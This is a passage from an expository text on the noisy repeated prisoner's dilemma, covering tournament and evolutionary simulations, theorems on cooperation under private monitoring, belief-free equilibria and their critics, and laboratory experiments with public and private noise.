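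The payoffs were T = 6, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 1. Each pair of strategies played 50 games of 200 rounds, and Herrera and Kydd used the average scores to simulate 1,000 generations of evolution. In each generation they weighted a strategy's scores by how common its opponents were. Strategies that scored close to the leader became more common, and those further behind became rarer. They repeated this for every combination of implementation and perception error rates from 0 to 15 per cent, in steps of one percentage point.

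The table shows some of the average scores per round when both rates were 10 per cent.

| Strategy | Against itself | Against DLBA | Against the alternator | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cTFT** | 2.17 | 3.87 | 3.28 | 1.99 |
| **Generous tit-for-tat** | 2.52 | 3.86 | 3.30 | 1.95 |
| **CAMP** | 3.46 | 3.98 | 3.19 | 1.52 |
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | 3.53 | 3.89 | 2.93 | 1.99 |
| **DLBA** | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.08 | 1.67 |

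DLBA scored highest against itself and became the most common strategy at these error rates. Its score is better than it looks. Even two players who always tried to cooperate would average only 4.34, because a tenth of their moves would fail and each player would misread a tenth of the rest.

CAMP and tit-for-two-tats also kept a significant share of the population. CAMP scored slightly more against DLBA than DLBA did against itself, while DLBA scored more against CAMP than CAMP did against itself. Each therefore had an advantage when rare, which helps explain why they coexisted.

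DLBA finished as the most common strategy in 230 of the 256 combinations of error rates, tit-for-two-tats in 24 and CAMP in two. Tit-for-two-tats won mainly when implementation errors were absent or very rare. CAMP's two wins came at the highest rate of misperception, with implementation errors at 13 and 15 per cent. Herrera and Kydd conclude that when players disagree about the past, strategies that demand atonement do worse than those that don't.

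### Did misperception cause contrition to lose?

In the evolutionary simulations without misperception, tit-for-two-tats won when there were no implementation errors, and DLBA won at every nonzero rate. cTFT never came first, even without misperception, so these results don't show that misperception displaced it.

Without misperception, cTFT and DLBA do almost equally well against themselves. If a tenth of intended cooperative moves fail, two cTFT players cooperate 82.5 per cent of the time and two DLBA players 82.4 per cent. These figures are calculated from the rules; Herrera and Kydd do not report them. Both pairs average about 4.5 points, so DLBA's advantage must come from games against other strategies. One likely reason is that, against a partner who plays like tit-for-tat, a contrite player can restore cooperation only after its own errors, while a DLBA player can restore it after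 either player's errors.

The scores of strategies playing against copies of themselves are better evidence that misperception harms contrition. Adding misperception at a rate of 10 per cent reduces cTFT's score from about 4.5 to 2.17, but DLBA's only to 3.89. Part of each fall occurs because Herrera and Kydd base payoffs on perceived moves, which also lowers the score of two unconditional cooperators from 4.70 to 4.34. The rest of cTFT's fall comes from lost cooperation.

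The size of that loss depends heavily on the direction of the errors. Players in the tournament could mistake cooperation for defection but not the reverse. Implementation errors must also have been one-sided, because two permanent defectors averaged exactly 2.00. If a tenth of their defections had come out as cooperation, they would have averaged 2.26.

One-sided errors eventually trap two contrite players in mutual defection, just as they trap two tit-for-tat players. Each then believes that only the other is in bad standing, and no further error can restore cooperation. A score of 2.17 means they cooperated in only about one move in 15. When errors are rare and occur in both directions, with both types equally common, two contrite players cooperate two thirds of the time.

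### Which strategies the tournament left out

Generous tit-for-tat had little chance to do well, because Herrera and Kydd set it to forgive only 5 per cent of defections. The long-run formula for cooperation shows how much this mattered. With both error rates at 10 per cent, a player who forgives a fraction f of defections cooperates with probability

p′ = 0.9(0.9 + 0.1f)

after the partner cooperates, and with probability q′ = 0.9f after the partner defects. If two such players cooperate a fraction x of the time, each averages 2 + 2.6x points, since cooperating costs 1 point and perceived cooperation by the partner is worth 4.

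The next table compares scores calculated this way with those Herrera and Kydd report. The calculations for CAMP and Pavlov track all four outcomes of a round because those strategies also depend on the player's own last move.

| Strategy | Reported score against itself | Calculated score against itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous tit-for-tat, f = 5%** | 2.52 | 2.51 |
| **CAMP** | 3.46 | 3.44 |
| **Generous tit-for-tat, f = 1/3** | not entered | 3.70 |
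| **Generous tit-for-tat, f = 45%** | not entered | 3.90 |
| **Pavlov** | not entered | 3.71 |

The calculations closely match the reported scores for the two strategies that were in the tournament. If generous tit-for-tat had forgiven a third of defections, it would have scored more against itself than either CAMP or tit-for-two-tats. At 45 per cent, it would have matched DLBA. This rate isn't too generous for these payoffs, because a partner gains nothing by defecting until the forgiveness rate f reaches about 66 per cent.

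More forgiveness also makes a player easier for defectors to exploit, but DLBA has the same weakness. At f = 1/3, a generous player would average 1.70 against a permanent defector, compared with DLBA's 1.67. The tournament therefore gives little reason to prefer DLBA to a well-chosen level of random forgiveness. The generous player still might not have won the evolutionary simulation, because that also depends on the other pairings.

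Pavlov's absence is a similar gap. Pavlov would have scored more against itself than CAMP did against itself, and about the same as CAMP against permanent defectors. Because CAMP kept a significant share of the population, Pavlov might have too.

Basing payoffs on perceived moves matters less for these comparisons. If payoffs were based on actual moves, two players who cooperate a fraction x of the time would average 2 + 3x instead of 2 + 2.6x. This would raise every strategy's score against itself without changing how those scores rank.

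### Comparing all the simplest strategies

A researcher who chooses the competing strategies can unintentionally influence the result. One way to avoid this is to include every strategy of a given complexity. In *Automata, repeated games and noise*, Nowak, Sigmund and El-Sedy (1995) compared the 16 memory-one strategies that never randomise by calculating each one's long-run payoff against every other when implementation errors are very rare. El Seidy and colleagues extended the method to perception errors and to games in which chance decides who moves in each round.

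Even very rare errors can have different effects depending on their type. El Seidy and colleagues analyze a game between a grim trigger player, whose strategy is written (1, 0, 0, 0), and a CAMP player, whose strategy is (1, 0, 1, 1). With rare implementation errors, both cooperate in a fifth of rounds, the grim player exploits the CAMP player in two fifths, and both defect in the rest.

If the players make only perception errors, cooperation never returns once the grim player has defected. The grim player keeps defecting whatever it thinks its partner did, so only an accidental move of its own could restore cooperation. Instead, the two alternate between exploitation and mutual defection. With the usual payoffs, the CAMP player averages 1 point under implementation errors and half a point under perception errors, while the grim player averages 3 in both cases.

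In the game with random turns, El Seidy and colleagues calculated payoffs with one implementation error per thousand moves. They defined one strategy as outcompeting another if it does at least as well as the other against both strategies, and strictly better against one. Only two of the 16 strategies were not outcompeted. One was always-defect, and the other was a close relative of tit-for-tat that cooperates unless the partner has just moved and defected.

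### Letting strategies evolve

In *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, Ioannou (2013) used a computer to generate strategies as finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of internal states. Each state specifies a move and the next state, depending on whether the partner cooperates or defects. Tit-for-tat needs two states, and Ioannou allowed up to eight.

Ioannou ran 30 simulations at each error rate, with errors in both directions. Each began with 30 random automata, which played 200 rounds against each other and against themselves for the usual payoffs. The 20 with the highest scores survived, and the program filled the other 10 places with slightly altered copies of automata selected partly by score. It repeated this process for 500 generations.

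As errors became more common, the automata used fewer states. More of those states answered cooperation with defection, and fewer forgave a defection. Ioannou suggests that errors make it easier to disguise deliberate exploitation. Bendor and colleagues found the opposite, but their tournament had a fixed set of competitors, whereas in Ioannou's simulations new strategies could appear and exploit generous ones.

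At error rates of 0 and 1 per cent, various automata won, all of which responded to the partner's moves. At higher rates, always-defect took over more often. The table shows the approximate error rates at which it won half of the simulations.

| Errors included | Rate at which always-defect won half the time |
|---|---|
| **Both types, each at the same rate** | 2% |
| **Perception errors only** | 3.9% |
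| **Implementation errors only** | 5.3% |

The threshold is lower with both errors mostly because the two together produce more wrong moves. If each error occurs 2 per cent of the time, a tit-for-tat player makes the wrong move about 3.9 per cent of the time, which is the same as the threshold for perception errors alone. Ioannou suggests instead that the threshold is lower because two sources of uncertainty add extra randomness.

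The exact thresholds are also uncertain. Always-defect won 43 per cent of the simulations when the perception error rate was 3.8 per cent, and won 60 per cent when it was 3.9 per cent. With only 30 simulations at each rate, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

### Why perception errors did more damage

Ioannou concludes that perception errors harm cooperation more than implementation errors. For pairs of generous tit-for-tat players facing errors in both directions, implementation errors do more harm. Both results can hold because errors in an evolving population also affect which strategies survive.

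Ioannou argues that perception errors favour always-defect because permanent defectors are immune to them and can exploit partners who mistake their defections for cooperation. However, this doesn't give permanent defectors an extra advantage over tit-for-tat. In a population of permanent defectors with a 4 per cent error rate, a lone tit-for-tat player scores about 0.04 points less per round than the others under either type of error. If perception errors do favour always-defect, the reason must involve the other strategies that evolve.

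Ioannou also compares the errors by average payoffs, which can make implementation errors look less harmful than they are. Two permanent defectors each earn 1 point per round without errors. If each cooperates by accident 4 per cent of the time, they earn 1.12 on average. Implementation errors therefore raise the average score in a population that has largely stopped cooperating. This may be why average payoffs were lower with perception errors alone than with both types together. The number of simulations that always-defect won is a better measure, and by that measure perception errors still appear more harmful.

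The thresholds also depend on how quickly new strategies appear. Ioannou's program altered an average of one element in each new automaton's 25-element code. When he doubled or tripled that rate, always-defect had a much larger advantage. The 2 per cent threshold is therefore specific to these simulations, and cooperation could survive more errors if strategies changed more slowly.

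## Whether it is rational to punish a defection that may not have happened

A tit-for-tat player punishes every defection it sees, including some that never happened. Suppose Bob defects in 1 per cent of rounds and Alice misreads 5 per cent of his moves. In 10,000 rounds he defects 100 times, and she sees 95 of those defections. He cooperates the other 9,900 times, and she mistakes 495 of those moves for defections. Of the 590 apparent defections, 95, or about 16 per cent, are real.

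If Bob defects with probability d and Alice misreads a move with probability e, the chance that a defection she sees is real is

d(1 − e)/(d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e).

When Alice sees Bob defect once, he is more likely than not to have actually defected only if his defection rate, d, is greater than the rate at which she misreads him, e. The less often he has defected in the past, the more likely it is that she misread him.

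If the only errors are implementation errors, every defection Alice sees did occur, and both players know what their strategies prescribe next. She can therefore have good reason to punish Bob even if she is certain he didn't mean to defect. Under contrite tit-for-tat, for example, he accepts one punishment, so she gains by carrying it out. *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and van Damme, 1997) describes a similar case from a 1984 model of cartels by Edward Green and Robert Porter. The firms can't see one another's output, but they all see the market price, and a bad enough shock sets off punishment even though no firm has broken the agreement.

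It can be rational to punish a defection that everyone knows was an accident. But for Alice's punishment of Bob to be rational, her signal has to help her predict what he will do next, and after a perception error it may not.

### The argument against punishing

Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, sets out the problem with a two-round game. The first round is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. In the second round, each player chooses G or B. They get 3 each if both choose G, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. The second round represents the rest of the relationship, in which the players can do well together, do badly together, or fail to coordinate.

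If the players see each other's moves perfectly, they can cooperate in the first round and choose G in the second, with the threat of choosing B instead if anyone defects. A defector gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second.

Now suppose that each player gets only a private signal, good or bad. After mutual cooperation, each signal is good with probability 0.95. The argument against punishing then runs as follows:

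1. The two signals are independent given the moves, so a bad signal tells Alice nothing about which signal Bob received.
2. Bob's strategy is to cooperate in the first round, and Alice knows it. She is certain that he cooperated.
3. A bad signal can therefore only be noise. Bob has probably received a good signal and will probably choose G.
4. Alice does best to ignore her signal. She expects 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 points from G and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 from B.
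5. Bob can work this out too. If Alice will choose G whatever she sees, he gains a point by defecting in the first round and loses nothing afterwards.

The last step contradicts the second, so the players can't sustain cooperation this way. Wolitzky's theorem covers any signals that are independent given the moves, as long as a good signal is less than certain after mutual cooperation and no likelier after any other pair of moves. In every strict Nash equilibrium, both players defect in the first round. (An equilibrium is strict if a player who departs from it always does worse, which excludes ties.)

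Bhaskar and van Damme illustrate the argument with two traders, one who sends lychees and one who sends mangoes. Good fruit sometimes spoils on the way, and neither trader sees what the other received. In the second round each can punish by refusing to trade, but a trader who opens a crate of rotten mangoes knows that the partner sent good ones and that the partner expects to trade again. Bad fruit never improves in transit, so the argument also applies when players mistake cooperation for defection but never the reverse.

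In 1991 the economist Hitoshi Matsushima extended the result to games without a last round. As Wolitzky states it, the theorem has four conditions:

- The single-round game has only one Nash equilibrium, and the players don't randomize in it. The prisoner's dilemma qualifies.
- The players' signals are independent given the moves, and every signal is possible after every pair of moves.
- The players' strategies in the repeated game don't randomize either.
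- If two private histories lead a player to the same beliefs about the partner's history, the player behaves the same way after both. Matsushima called this independence of irrelevant information.

Under these conditions, the only equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection. The proof applies the two-round argument to the first round, then to the second, and so on.

If Bob plays tit-for-tat, he responds only to Alice's last move, so what she thinks she saw him do doesn't affect her future payoffs. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1, a 5 per cent rate of misreading and δ close to 1, each punishment saves her 1 point but loses her an average of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 points in the next round. She would do better to cooperate whatever she sees, but if she did, Bob would do better to defect.

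Implementation errors don't create this difficulty. Contrite tit-for-tat never randomizes, and it is still a best reply to itself when patient players sometimes defect by mistake. But when players misread each other independently, by Matsushima's theorem no cooperative strategy can both avoid randomizing and be a best reply to itself.

### The jump at perfect observation

In this argument, even a tiny observation error makes cooperation collapse as completely as a much larger one would. With perfect observation, a bad signal proves to Alice that Bob defected. If observation is 99.9999 per cent accurate, a bad signal has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring by mistake, while Bob's strategy gives defection a chance of exactly zero. Alice should therefore attribute a bad signal to error, which leaves her no reason to punish Bob.

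The formula for Alice's belief gives the same result. When d is zero, the chance that a defection is real is zero for every positive e. If Alice has a little doubt about Bob, so that d is 1 per cent, and e is one in a million, the chance is 99.99 per cent. The damage therefore comes from her complete certainty about him.

How much doubt Alice needs before choosing B depends on the payoffs. In Wolitzky's game, she should choose B only if she thinks Bob is less than 25 per cent likely to choose G. Suppose Bob sometimes defects in the first round and then chooses B, and that Alice's signal is wrong 5 per cent of the time. A bad signal should then change her choice only if he defects more than about 13 per cent of the time. If her signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the threshold falls to about 3 per cent.

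Accidental slips can also supply the doubt. Suppose Bob plays contrite tit-for-tat with the usual payoffs, further errors are rare, and δ is close to 1. Alice sees a defection and considers punishing him once and then cooperating. If he really slipped, he accepts the punishment and she gains 2 points. If she misread him, she gains 2 points and then loses 3 when he retaliates. Punishing pays if the chance that the defection was real is above one third, or roughly if slips are more than half as common as misreadings. At the 16 per cent in the opening example, she should let it pass. (This covers a single decision. It doesn't prove that the players' whole strategies form an equilibrium.)

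Matsushima's theorem does not apply to slips because Bob knows when he has made one. Alice's bad signal then carries some information about what Bob knows, so the players' information is no longer independent given their intended moves.

### Defecting on purpose

Players can also deliberately create doubt about whether a defection happened. Bhaskar and van Damme observe that under private monitoring "cooperation requires defection", because a player has a reason to act on a bad signal only if the partner defects some of the time.

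Their construction applies to Wolitzky's game with almost perfect signals. Each player picks one of two plans at random. The first plan is to cooperate, then choose G after a good signal and B after a bad one. The second is to defect, then choose B. The table gives a player's total over both rounds.

| | Partner uses the cooperative plan | Partner uses the defecting plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative plan** | 5 | 0 |
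| **Defecting plan** | 4 | 1 |

A player is willing to randomize only if both plans have the same expected payoff, which happens when the partner cooperates exactly half the time. Each player then averages 2.5 points, less than the 3 they could get by defecting in the first round and choosing G in the second regardless. Better observation doesn't help, because the table already assumes that errors are vanishingly rare.

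The punishment is too harsh because it makes defection so unattractive that players will defect only if their partner often does too. Bhaskar and van Damme soften it with a public random event that both players see after the first round, such as the weather. Suppose the players agree to forget the first round and both choose G on sunny days, which come 40 per cent of the time. A player who defected then expects 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 points in the second round instead of 1. The two plans now earn the same expected points when each player cooperates five times in six, and the average rises to 4.3. As the chance of sun approaches one half, cooperation approaches certainty and the average approaches 5.

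The forgiveness has to be shared. If Alice forgave by tossing her own coin, she would risk choosing G while Bob chose B.

In 1997, Tadashi Sekiguchi used deliberate randomization to sustain cooperation in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Bhaskar and Obara extended his result to all prisoner's dilemma payoffs and to more than two players in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (2000). Each player starts with grim trigger with probability π and with permanent defection otherwise, then tracks the probability that the partner is still cooperating.

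Suppose π is 90 per cent and each player independently misreads 5 per cent of moves. If Alice cooperates in the first round and sees a defection, her estimate that Bob will go on cooperating falls, by Bayes' rule, from 90 to 31 per cent. If she sees cooperation, it rises to 94 per cent. If she had been certain at the start that Bob was cooperating, her estimate would have been 95 per cent after either signal. Because she is uncertain, the signal changes her estimate enough that she is right to defect after seeing a defection.

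Bob will randomize only if grim trigger and permanent defection give him the same expected payoff. With the usual payoffs and these error rates, that requires δ to be about 0.56. More patient players have too much to gain from cooperating to be indifferent. At δ = 0.9, a player would prefer grim trigger if the chance that the partner was cooperating was above 13 per cent. After a long run of good signals, one apparent defection would lower the player's estimate of that chance only to about 46 per cent, so the player would ignore it.

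Bhaskar and Obara's remedy is again a public random event. If it restarts the game in about three rounds out of eight, players with δ = 0.9 weigh the future of the current game as if δ were 0.56, and they average about 2.6 points per round. As errors become rarer, the players can start with more trust, and the average approaches the 3 points of full cooperation. The jump disappears, but only because both players are willing to begin some games by defecting.

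### Signals that are nearly shared

The first premise of the argument can also be false. If hot weather tends to spoil both shipments at once, a trader who receives bad fruit has reason to think the partner did too. The partner is then likely to stop trading, and the trader's best reply is to stop as well.

Bhaskar and van Damme work out how strongly Alice's and Bob's errors must be correlated for Alice to punish. If both cooperated and Alice received a bad signal, the chance that Bob received a good one is (1 − e)(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With Wolitzky's payoffs, Alice punishes only if this chance is below one quarter, so ρ must be at least 0.75 when errors are very rare.

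More noise can make Alice willing to punish. At ρ = 0.74, she is willing if the error rate is 5 per cent but not if it is 1 per cent, because rarer errors make it more likely that Bob's signal was good when hers was bad.

Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, study repeated games in which private signals almost always agree. The courier's website from earlier would be an example if it occasionally showed Alice and Bob different pages. Mailath and Morris start from strict equilibria of the game in which everyone sees the same signal, and ask which remain equilibria when the signals can differ slightly.

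Strategies remain equilibria if they depend only on a fixed number of recent signals. If the players see different signals, the difference stops affecting play after that many rounds, and until then each can be confident that the other probably saw the same thing. Strategies generally do not remain equilibria if an early signal can affect play indefinitely. Mailath and Morris prove this for strategies with finitely many internal states when private signals are varied enough. In such cases, some sequence of signals leaves a player almost sure that the others are in a different state.

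The result fits the earlier finding that Pavlov, with its one-round memory, recovers from a misreading and contrite tit-for-tat does not. But short memory is not enough, because Matsushima's theorem also covers strategies with short memories. The signals must also be nearly shared, and the partner does not share an ordinary perception error. Two parties who want to cooperate this way must change how they get their information, for example by consulting the same records.

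### Making the partner indifferent

A third solution is to drop the requirement that players ignore irrelevant information. If punishing and forgiving always give Alice the same payoff, she loses nothing by punishing when she sees an apparent defection, even if she is sure it never happened.

*Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) calls an equilibrium belief-free if each player's strategy stays optimal whatever the partner has seen and done. Michele Piccione, and separately Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, had constructed such equilibria for the prisoner's dilemma. Wolitzky gives a simple version.

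We can rescale the payoffs so that each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. A lone defector then gets 1 + G, and the other player gets −L. The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 2, 1, 0 and −½, so G = 1 and L = ½.

Alice is in one of two states. In the good state she cooperates, and each time she sees a defection she moves to the bad state with probability p. In the bad state she defects, and each time she sees cooperation she returns to the good state with probability r. Let V₁ be Bob's average payoff from now on when Alice is in the good state, and V₀ his average when she is in the bad state. If he cooperates while she is in the good state, she misreads him with probability e, and

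V₁ = (1 − δ) + δ[V₁ − ep(V₁ − V₀)].

If he defects, she notices with probability 1 − e, and

V₁ = (1 − δ)(1 + G) + δ[V₁ − (1 − e)p(V₁ − V₀)].

Bob is indifferent if both equations hold. Subtracting one from the other gives

δp(V₁ − V₀) = (1 − δ)G/(1 − 2e),

and putting this back into the first equation gives

V₁ = 1 − eG/(1 − 2e).

For G = 1 and e = 0.05, that is 0.944, or 2.89 points per round on the usual scale. The same steps for the bad state give V₀ = eL/(1 − 2e), which is 0.028.

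Defecting gains Bob G and raises his chance of an adverse signal by 1 − 2e, so the punishment after each adverse signal must reduce his payoff by G/(1 − 2e) on average to cancel the gain. A player who cooperates still receives this punishment with probability e. If G = 1 and the error rate is 5 per cent, each punishment reduces Bob's payoff by 1.11, and he loses 0.056 per round on average even if he always cooperates.

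As errors vanish, the payoff approaches 1 continuously. Alice is mostly lenient. At δ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, she moves to the bad state after 13 per cent of the defections she sees, but she is slow to return, doing so after 7 per cent of the cooperative moves she sees. Bob uses the same rule towards her, so she is indifferent too and is willing to follow it.

Generous tit-for-tat at its limit of forgiveness works the same way in the donation game. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 5 per cent rate of misreading, the limit is forgiving 63 per cent of defections when δ is close to 1, and two players who use it average 1.94 of a possible 2 points. That is 0.972 on the rescaled payoffs, the value the formula gives for G = ½. A player who forgives only a third of defections deters cheating comfortably, but each punishment against a partner with the same rule saves 1 point and loses 1.8, so a selfish player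 would stop punishing. Forgiving less than the limit therefore works only if something other than self-interest makes the players punish.

### How much cooperation is possible in theory

The folk theorem described earlier shows that patient players can sustain any level of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In repeated games generally, it covers every combination of average payoffs that the players could jointly produce, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew the basic result before anyone published it.

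Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved a folk theorem for players with private signals, which can be independent but must be accurate enough. Ely and colleagues showed that belief-free strategies don't yield a folk theorem in most other games, even as the noise approaches zero.

Later work combined indifference with review phases, in which players repeat one action for many rounds and judge their partner by the total number of bad signals. A single misreading barely changes that total. Over 1,000 rounds with a 5 per cent error rate, a steady cooperator appears to defect about 50 times, give or take 7, and a steady defector about 950 times. Matsushima used reviews to prove a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals that carry very little information.

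The most general result is Takuo Sugaya's 2022 folk theorem, which covers games beyond the prisoner's dilemma and, in Wolitzky's description of this line of work, very general private monitoring. The signals don't have to be nearly accurate if they carry enough information about what the others did. So in principle, patient players can cooperate almost fully despite private misperception.

Sugaya's theorem doesn't contradict Matsushima's 1991 result, because the two concern different strategies. Matsushima's players never randomize and never act on information that is irrelevant to them. Players in the belief-free constructions do act on such information, but only because no alternative would give them a higher payoff.

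### Objections to relying on indifference

A player who is indifferent about punishing has no reason to do it or to refrain. Wolitzky calls the realism of belief-free strategies debatable for this reason. If a player's tastes vary slightly from round to round, one would expect those tastes to break the tie rather than an irrelevant past signal.

In *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, Heller (2017) considers a large population in which successful strategies spread. Suppose everyone uses the rule above, with δ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, and starts in the good state. A newcomer who always defects scores 2.89 points per round against them, the same as they score against each other, because their rule makes every partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Against a newcomer, another newcomer gets 1 point per round, but an established player gets only about 0.53, because it keeps cooperating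 for a while. Defectors therefore do as well as established players against the established population and better against other defectors, so they spread from any starting share.

Heller proves that permanent defection is the only belief-free equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma that passes even a mild test of stability. An equilibrium fails the test if a series of invasions can lead the population away from it to a strategy that no newcomer can displace. The mixed equilibria of Bhaskar and Obara also fail. Players in these equilibria already choose permanent defection some of the time, so it earns as much against the mixture as the other strategies do, and it earns more than they do against permanent defection.

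This objection is serious if strategies spread by imitation or selection. It is weaker for two governments or firms that choose their strategies deliberately, since newcomers won't replace them. Generous tit-for-tat at its limit of forgiveness has the same weakness even without errors. The earlier simulations also show that cooperation can return after defectors have spread.

Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, object that indifference requires the players to know the discount factor exactly. In the example, Alice's 13 per cent is correct only for δ = 0.9. If Bob's discount factor is 0.95, he strictly prefers to cooperate and will no longer punish her. If it is 0.85, he strictly prefers to defect. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore look for strategies that remain optimal at every discount factor above some level, which they call Blackwell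 equilibria after the mathematician David Blackwell.

With perfect observation, patient players can cooperate even if their strategies must also suit everyone more patient than they are. Contrite tit-for-tat meets this requirement under implementation errors, since with the usual payoffs it works at every δ above 2/3. But Cavounidis and colleagues prove that, under the same requirement, the players of a prisoner's dilemma defect in every round if private signals are independent given the moves and every signal is always possible. Their theorem rules out mixed equilibria too, because players randomize only if they are indifferent. The requirement is demanding, though, since two people can keep cooperating with a strategy that suits their actual patience, even if it would not suit everyone more patient.

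Barton (2026), in *(Ab)using Indifference*, reaches a similar conclusion from small private differences in preference. Suppose Bob's gain from defecting varies slightly around 1 from round to round, and only he knows its value. Alice has set her punishments for a gain of exactly 1. Bob then cooperates when his gain is 0.97 and defects when it is 1.03, whatever he saw her do. Since his moves no longer respond to hers, she can defect safely. Barton proves that with such differences, belief-free equilibria can't sustain cooperation. Nearby strategies might still approximate them, but each player would then have to care about what the other had seen.

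| | What the result assumes | What it rules out in the prisoner's dilemma | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heller** | A large population, occasional newcomers, and signals that are all possible after any moves | Cooperation in belief-free equilibria, including those with review phases, and Bhaskar and Obara's mixed equilibria | Strongly correlated signals; communication |
| **Cavounidis and colleagues** | Strategies must suit all high discount factors; independent private signals | All cooperation | Shared signals; the case of correlated private signals |
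| **Barton** | Slight private differences in each round's payoffs; independent private signals; tastes that don't depend on the past | Belief-free cooperation, and any cooperation without randomizing that relies on private signals | Shared or slightly correlated signals; mixed equilibria based on beliefs; tastes that do depend on the past |

Barton also argues informally that the two approaches predict opposite responses to noise. In the belief-free example, Alice has to punish more often as her observation gets worse. She punishes 12 per cent of apparent defections when the error rate is 1 per cent, and 17 per cent when it is 10 per cent. If players instead act on their beliefs and differ in their preferences, Barton expects worse observation to make them more lenient. In one experiment that Heller cites, subjects retaliated more severely when they could observe more accurately, which is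 closer to the second prediction.

### Complaints and resentment

Bhaskar and van Damme show that, in their game, nobody who receives a crate of rotten mangoes telephones the sender to complain, even though a complaint is public and could give the traders the shared record they lack. Refusing to trade hurts both sides, so a trader who is sure that the fruit spoiled in transit would lose by complaining and gain nothing. The same reasoning applies to any fixed number of rounds, working back from the last.

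Complaints can work when there is no fixed last round. Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Matsushima, proved folk theorems in 1998 for players who publicly report their private signals. Heller finds that these equilibria are stable by his test. Players do strictly worse if they depart from the prescribed moves, and they have no reason to lie because their reports don't affect their own payoffs.

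The players have no selfish reason to tell the truth either. By Barton's argument, even a slight private preference for one message over another would make their reports uninformative. But a slight dislike of lying would have the opposite effect, because the report a player preferred to send would then depend on what that player saw.

Resentment can also give a player a reason to punish. Barton's result doesn't apply to players whose preferences depend on what happened before, and Herrera and Kydd argue that people feel more injured by an act when they believe it is a violation. If seeing a defection makes Alice want to retaliate, she no longer has to be indifferent between punishing and not punishing, and Bob has a reason to cooperate. But because she resents what she believes she saw, she will also punish him for some defections he never committed.

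## Experiments with people under shared and private noise

In theory, two selfish players who misread each other independently can cooperate only if they randomise in exactly the right way. In laboratory experiments, people don't seem to do that, but many cooperate anyway. In one experiment, they cooperated as often as people who saw every move correctly.

### One game with three kinds of information

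Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ran that experiment with 206 people in New York, and a journal published it in 2019. Each person played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. After each round another followed with probability 0.9, so a game lasted about ten rounds. Each move sent the partner a signal that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. A player's points depended on its own move and the signal it received:

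| | Signal that partner cooperated | Signal that partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 46 | 8 |
| **You defect** | 54 | 16 |

Cooperating therefore cost a player 8 points and gave the partner 30.4 on average. Each person played under one of three conditions:

- **Perfect:** players saw the partner's true move. Their points still varied at random, with the same odds as in the other conditions.
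- **Public:** players saw the signal about the partner's move and the signal the partner received about their own.
- **Private:** players saw only the signal about the partner's move.

The public and private conditions differ only in whether players know what signal the other received. If Bob cooperates and Alice gets a bad signal, she receives 8 points instead of 46 in both conditions, but Bob knows what she saw only in the public one.

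The private condition reproduces a perception error, with payoffs that follow the perceived move, as in Herrera and Kydd's model. The public condition is close to an implementation error, but Bob still pays the 8 points for cooperating, which he would have saved if he had defected by mistake. The other player doesn't receive the benefit of his cooperation, and both of them know it. If payoffs had followed the true moves, the only error would have been in the report both players saw.

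The table shows how often people cooperated. The first two rows cover the last four games of each session, when people had some experience.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First round** | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| **All rounds** | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| **After cooperating and seeing cooperation** | 94.6% | 92.2% | 92.1% |
| **After cooperating and seeing defection** | 41.4% | 55.3% | 46.9% |
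| **After defecting and seeing cooperation** | 22.3% | 47.0% | 35.1% |
| **After defecting and seeing defection** | 11.4% | 13.5% | 10.5% |

The last four rows have the form of a memory-one strategy (R, S, T, P), though they average over people who played very differently.

Cooperation was no lower under private noise than with perfect observation. Between two tit-for-tat players, the same noise would have cut cooperation from 100 to about 68 per cent in games of this length. People offset some of the damage by reacting less sharply to a bad signal.

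The effect of making the noise private is less clear. Over all rounds, people cooperated 12 percentage points less in the private condition than in the public one, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only four sessions per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The gap in the first round was also 12 points and was significant.

After every game, Aoyagi and colleagues also showed both players the full record of moves and signals, which people rarely get outside a laboratory. The players could use it to learn how often a bad signal had been false.

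### Inferring strategies from choices

A person's choices don't directly reveal their strategy. Someone who cooperates after a bad signal may be playing tit-for-two-tats, forgiving at random, or cooperating unconditionally. Researchers usually estimate strategies with a method that Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011. The researchers list candidate strategies and assume that each person follows one throughout, apart from occasional mistakes. They then calculate how likely each person's choices would be under each candidate, and find the mix of strategies that makes everyone's choices most likely.

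Private signals make it harder to estimate people's strategies from their choices. Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, point out that theory predicts randomised strategies in this case, while the usual lists of candidate strategies contain only ones that never randomise. If someone forgives at random, the estimation method has to treat some of those choices as mistakes or assign the person a strategy with a longer memory.

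Aoyagi and colleagues used a list of 15 strategies, none of them randomised. The next table shows the three most common in each condition, and the share of people using "lenient" strategies, which can leave a single bad signal unpunished.

| Condition | Most common strategies | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect** | Always-defect 31%, tit-for-tat 18%, grim trigger 12% | 33% |
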